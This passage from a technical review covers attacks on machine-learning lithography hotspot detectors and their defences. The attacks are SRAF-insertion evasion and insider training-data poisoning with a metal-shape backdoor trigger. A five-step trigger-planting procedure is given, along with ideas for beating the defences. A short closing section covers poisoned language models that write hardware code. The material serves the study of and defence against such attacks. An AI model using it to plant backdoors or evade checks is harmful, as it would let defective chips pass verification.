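Regenerating the SRAFs would require some extra computing, although the neural networks Liu and colleagues mention for predicting where SRAFs should go might make it quick. The buyer would also need the vias as originally drawn, since the vendor could have altered the corrected openings too. The detector's verdict would apply only to the regenerated mask, so the buyer would have to manufacture the block with the new SRAFs. Nobody seems to have proposed regeneration as a defence, perhaps because foundries normally create the SRAFs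 themselves.

A buyer could also exploit the way the published attacks stop. Both searches by Liu and colleagues end at the first SRAF that changes the detector's verdict, so the detector would still classify the clip as a hotspot without that SRAF. If the buyer reran the detector with each SRAF removed in turn, every clip edited by these attacks would be classified as a hotspot at least once. The buyer could then send any clip with a hotspot verdict to the simulator.

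Deleting a genuine SRAF can spoil a via, so the check would also flag many unedited clips, and no study has measured how many. An attacker who knew about the check could insert a few extra SRAFs so that no single deletion would restore the original classification. The check would also miss attacks that only remove SRAFs.

Two related methods, neither designed to stop an attacker, simulate the clips the detector is unsure about. *Litho-GPA*, by Ye, Alawieh and colleagues, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a level of confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold set by the user, the prediction counts as untrusted and simulation can decide the label. *Bridging the Gap Between Layout Pattern Sampling and Hotspot Detection* (2018) applies a similar idea during training, choosing uncertain and varied clips for simulation so that the detector learns more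 from fewer labels.

Simulating uncertain clips would probably still catch many of the published edits, because an attack that stops as soon as the probability drops below 0.5 often leaves it only slightly below. A buyer with Network A could, for example, simulate every clip that scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The attacker would then have to keep inserting SRAFs until the probability fell below 0.3, which would take more edits and sometimes fail within the limit of 20. Keeping the 0.3 cutoff secret would help a little. A detector that returned only a label would help more, since the attacker couldn't tell how far the edits had lowered the probability.

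An uncertainty band would require the buyer to run more simulation, which neural detection is meant to reduce. In *Machine learning to improve accuracy of fast lithographic hotspot detection*, for example, Kang, Kabeel and colleagues (2019) aim to shorten the check by sending less of the layout to the simulator. The added time would depend on how many ordinary clips fall inside the band, which could be a large share for a detector as inaccurate as Network A.

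A full simulation of the finished mask doesn't depend on the detector. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran one on their corrected masks before printing any wafers. They first tested about 200 billion pairs of edges against eight mask rules, then simulated the edge placement error at best focus and with defocus in both directions. The defocus runs could expose an edit that spoiled the print only when out of focus, a case that the labels used to train and retrain Network A may not cover.

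## Trigger shapes planted in the training data

Retraining a detector on edited clips only helps if the rest of its training data is trustworthy. A designer who supplies some of that data can prepare an attack before the detector is trained. The designer adds a chosen shape to harmless clips and correctly labels them as non-hotspots. The network learns to associate the shape with non-hotspots, and the designer later draws the same shape near a real hotspot to hide it from the detector. Machine-learning researchers call this attack a backdoor and the shape its trigger.

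*Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) tested this attack on a hotspot detector for metal wiring. One small piece of added metal made the detector miss 97% of the hotspots that contained it. The longer journal version, *Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD* (2020), repeated the attack with more networks, a second trigger and different amounts of poisoned data.

### What the attacker needs

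To fool a detector trained on clean data, an attacker has to search for new layout edits for every clip. With a backdoor, the attacker does most of the work before training and never has to query the detector.

| | Edits against an honest detector | Trigger planted in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | The layout, plus the detector's weights or repeated access to its output | Some of the training clips, and later the layout |
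| Work for each layout | A new search, with up to thousands of detector runs | One insertion and a rule check |
| Added shapes | Different for each clip | The same shape in the same position |
| If the team retrains the detector | The edits may stop working | The trigger should still work if the poisoned clips stay in the data |

In both cases, the attacker needs a lithography simulation to be sure that the edited clip is still a hotspot.

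The trigger is also harder to remove by accident because it is part of the drawn metal rather than an SRAF that a foundry might replace.

### Why the network trusts the shape

The poisoned clips contain no false labels, so it may seem odd that they can mislead a network. A simplified model shows how this happens. Let s be the evidence for a hotspot that the network finds in the ordinary shapes of a clip, and let w be the amount it subtracts when the trigger is present. With the usual loss for two classes, a non-hotspot that contains the trigger adds

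ln(1 + e^(s − w))

to the training loss. This always falls as w rises. A hotspot with the trigger would add ln(1 + e^(w − s)), which rises with w, but the poisoned training data contains no such clip. Training therefore has a reason to increase w and little reason to stop.

Suppose a hotspot has an s of 3, which gives it a hotspot probability of 95%. If w has reached 5, adding the trigger lowers the total to −2 and the probability to 12%.

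Learning the shortcut can also reduce the network's errors. Before the attack, the detector in the conference study wrongly flagged 18% of ordinary non-hotspots. If its error rate on the poisoned clips was the same, it would have wrongly flagged more than 1,300 of them, and recognising the trigger was an easy way to correct those errors.

### Choosing and planting the trigger

The attacker in both studies is an insider who designs layouts at a chip company. The insider doesn't choose the network or control its training, and has to give every contributed clip its true label from simulation. The added shapes can't break design rules or change the circuit. The insider also can't deliberately add hotspots, and aims to keep existing ones from being detected.

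In the journal version, Liu and colleagues prepare the poisoned clips in five steps:

1. Pick a few of the smallest metal shapes that already occur in non-hotspot clips, such as a cross or a square, so that the trigger looks ordinary.
2. Try each shape at regularly spaced positions in 100 clips.
3. Choose the position where the most clips pass the design-rule check. The trigger has to stay at least 65 nm from all other metal.
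4. Insert the shape at that position in every non-hotspot clip in the collection.
5. Check and simulate the results, and keep only legal clips that are still non-hotspots.

Producing and simulating one poisoned clip took about 0.9 seconds, so the 7,586 clips for the first trigger needed roughly two hours of computing, not counting rejected attempts.

### Results on triggered hotspots

The conference study used a cosine-transform network with four convolutional layers. Its clean training data was 72,363 non-hotspot clips and 104,855 hotspot clips, each 1,110 nm on a side, from a dataset that Reddy, Xanthopoulos and Makris prepared from an open-source circuit design. A clip counted as a hotspot if simulation placed enough of an error marker inside a central square of 195 by 195 nm. Trained on this data alone, the network detected 95% of hotspots and correctly classified 82% of non-hotspots.

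The team then added the 7,586 poisoned clips, equal to 4.3% of the clean data, and retrained the network. The retrained network labelled 97% of the test hotspots containing the trigger as non-hotspots. In the journal version, a network of the same design kept its 95% accuracy on ordinary hotspots and gained two percentage points on ordinary non-hotspots, so a routine accuracy test would have shown nothing wrong.

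A deeper network, with eight convolutional layers, missed every triggered hotspot with either trigger. Depth may have helped Network B resist SRAF edits, but it made a network slightly easier to fool here. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network with more capacity also learns the trigger better. The attack worked about as well on a residual network, on networks with between an eighth and half of their weights fixed at zero, and on a network whose weights could take only two values.

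The attack's success depended strongly on the amount of poisoned data. When the poisoned clips equaled 0.05% of the clean data, or about 90 clips, the deeper network still classified most triggered clips correctly. The triggers began to change its classifications at 0.1% for one trigger and 0.3% for the other, and at 3% the attack succeeded almost every time. These thresholds are approximate because the team trained only one network at each level.

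The result at 0.05% also serves as a control. It shows that the added metal doesn't fool a detector by itself and that the poisoned training data is responsible.

The success rate counts all triggered hotspots, including those the detector would have missed anyway. With 95% hotspot accuracy, this makes little difference. It matters more whether the clips were still hotspots with the trigger added. Liu and colleagues describe keeping only clips whose simulated label stays the same after the trigger is added, and say that an attacker can do the same for hotspots. If they prepared their test hotspots this way, as the description implies, the 97% is a true attack success rate. They don't report how many hotspots the trigger repaired.

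### Does one shape work everywhere?

The same shape works on different layouts, but only where it fits. The team tried to insert the trigger into every clip, and it was usable in 13,888 of the 145,489 hotspots in the test data, or about one in ten. With the trigger added, the rest failed the design-rule check or, presumably, changed their label. The 97% therefore applies only to the usable hotspots, and an insider who needed to hide one particular hotspot would usually be unable to use the trigger on it.

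When the training data contained both triggers, the deeper network learned both, and either one could hide up to 99% of the hotspots that contained it. The team left other trigger positions and sizes for later work. Position could matter in practice because the insider may not know exactly where the company's software will cut the layout into clips.

The low share of usable clips also makes the poisoning harder. The team drew on all the non-hotspots in the collection, while a real insider might supply only a small part of them. A designer who contributed a tenth of the data and found room for the trigger in a tenth of their own non-hotspots could poison only about 0.4% of the total. At that level the network had begun to respond to the trigger, but the attack was not yet reliable. To reach 3%, the insider would need access to other people's clips or have to draw layouts with a gap in the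 right place.

### Looking for the poisoned clips

Simulating the training clips again wouldn't expose the attack, since their labels are correct. Liu and colleagues also plotted the compressed clips with similar ones close together, and the poisoned clips didn't stand out.

A more direct search of the training data might expose the trigger, at least in the published version of the attack. Thousands of clips contained the same piece of metal at the same coordinates, and all of them were non-hotspots. Each also had an unedited copy, because the team kept the originals when it added the poisoned clips. Comparing these near-duplicates would reveal the trigger as the only difference. The insider could leave out the unedited copies, but the repeated shape would remain. Neither study reports trying such a search.

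In the poisoned network's next-to-last layers, triggered clips produced activity clearly different from that of ordinary clips with the same true label, while in a clean network the two groups overlapped. The team left open whether a defence could use this difference.

According to Liu and colleagues, some existing backdoor defences are unsuitable here because the poisoned clips have correct labels and the triggers must obey design rules. Another defence adds noise to the training images, which isn't easy to do with a layout.

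The researchers instead tested a majority vote among three networks. They divided the training data among three simulated design teams, one of them dishonest, and trained a separate network on each team's clips.

| Network design and trigger | Attack success, one network trained on all data | Attack success, vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, trigger 1 | 97% | 13% |
| Smaller, trigger 2 | 96% | 15% |
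| Deeper, trigger 1 | 100% | 7% |
| Deeper, trigger 2 | 100% | 10% |

Accuracy on ordinary clips did not fall. Most of the remaining successful attacks are probably due to ordinary errors by the clean networks. On clips with the trigger, the poisoned network votes non-hotspot almost every time, so the vote fails whenever either clean network also misses the hotspot. If each clean network independently misses 5% of hotspots, the vote fails about 10% of the time.

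The vote works only if the company knows who supplied each clip. If it mixed everyone's clips before dividing them, all three networks would learn the trigger. The vote also fails if two of the three teams are dishonest.

### Breaking the link with altered copies

*Bias Busters*, by the same New York University group with Reddy and Makris, proposes a defence in which the defender makes slightly altered copies of the training clips, discards any that break the design rules and simulates the rest to find their correct labels. The defender doesn't need to know who supplied a clip, which clips are poisoned or what the trigger looks like.

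Small changes in a layout can turn a non-hotspot into a hotspot. If this happens to a copy of a poisoned clip, the copy becomes a hotspot that contains the trigger, the kind of example the insider kept out of the data. In the simplified model, such clips add the missing term ln(1 + e^(w − s)). For a triggered hotspot with s = 3, this term is about 0.05 if the network ignores the trigger and 2.1 if w is 5. With enough of these clips, relying on the trigger raises the training loss too much, so the network has to rely on the other shapes. The defender doesn't need to find the trigger, because copying the clip copies the trigger too.

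Liu and colleagues tested the defence on two networks. It cut the attack's success rate from 81% to 3% on one and from 84% to 1% on the other. The test included only 106 triggered hotspots, so the final rates correspond to about three clips and one clip. With sampling error alone, the true rates could be as high as roughly 8% and 5%. The team also trained each network only once.

Simulation takes the most computing time. Checking and simulating a copy took about 0.9 seconds, so five copies of every non-hotspot in the conference study's training data would take nearly four days on a single processor thread, or about an hour on a hundred. A company would do this once per training set, and the extra clips might improve the detector even if nobody had poisoned the data.

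Adversarial retraining would be a poor substitute here, because a search that inserts SRAFs has no particular reason to produce the insider's metal shape.

### A stronger attacker

Liu and colleagues did not test an insider who anticipates the defence. They could plant the trigger only in clips that print with a wide margin. Small changes would rarely turn those clips into hotspots, so few of the altered copies would contradict the shortcut. The defender could make larger changes, which might make the layouts less realistic.

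An attacker could also place the trigger exactly 65 nm from its neighbours. Any change that narrowed one of those gaps would break the spacing rule, and the defender would discard the copy. This would matter most if many of the discarded copies would have become hotspots. Nobody has published a test of either idea.

A better trigger might also need fewer poisoned clips. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes an attack on general machine-learning data that needs little poison, keeps the labels correct, and computes its trigger from a formula instead of searching for one. It reports better results than earlier attacks that make similarly small changes to the input. The method doesn't carry over directly to layouts, because they can't hold faint changes and a trigger has to be a legal shape. But the results suggest that the 3% needed in the hotspot study is not a fixed minimum.

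### Recent work on poisoned design models

No new study of poisoned layout models seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The error-marker detector of Sun and colleagues would be an interesting target, since it learns where defects are as well as which clips have them. Learning defect locations might not protect it, because the correct defect map for a non-hotspot is blank, and poisoned clips could train the network to output a blank map whenever the trigger is present.

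Research has moved largely to language models that write hardware code, which software turns into a circuit design. *RTL-Breaker* (2024) describes a poisoned model that produced a faulty memory buffer when the request used a particular signal name. The buffer skipped a write whenever the incoming data had one specific value. On a standard benchmark, the poisoned model still scored 95% as high as the clean one. According to *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), attackers in this field typically poison 1% to 5% of the data. The amounts that worked on hotspot detectors fall within that range.

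The poisoned examples in these attacks contain malicious code, so a defender can try to recognise them one by one. *SafeTune* (2026), for instance, filters the training data by examining each request together with the structure of its code. In the hotspot attack, a poisoned layout clip has nothing wrong with it on its own, and a defender can detect the poisoning only from the pattern across many clips.

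The hotspot trigger is a metal shape that is supposed to print, so an investigator who knew the shape could find it in the finished chip. *PoisonedGNN* (2023), by contrast, attacks graph networks that look for malicious circuits, and its triggers disappear when software converts the circuit's code into gates.
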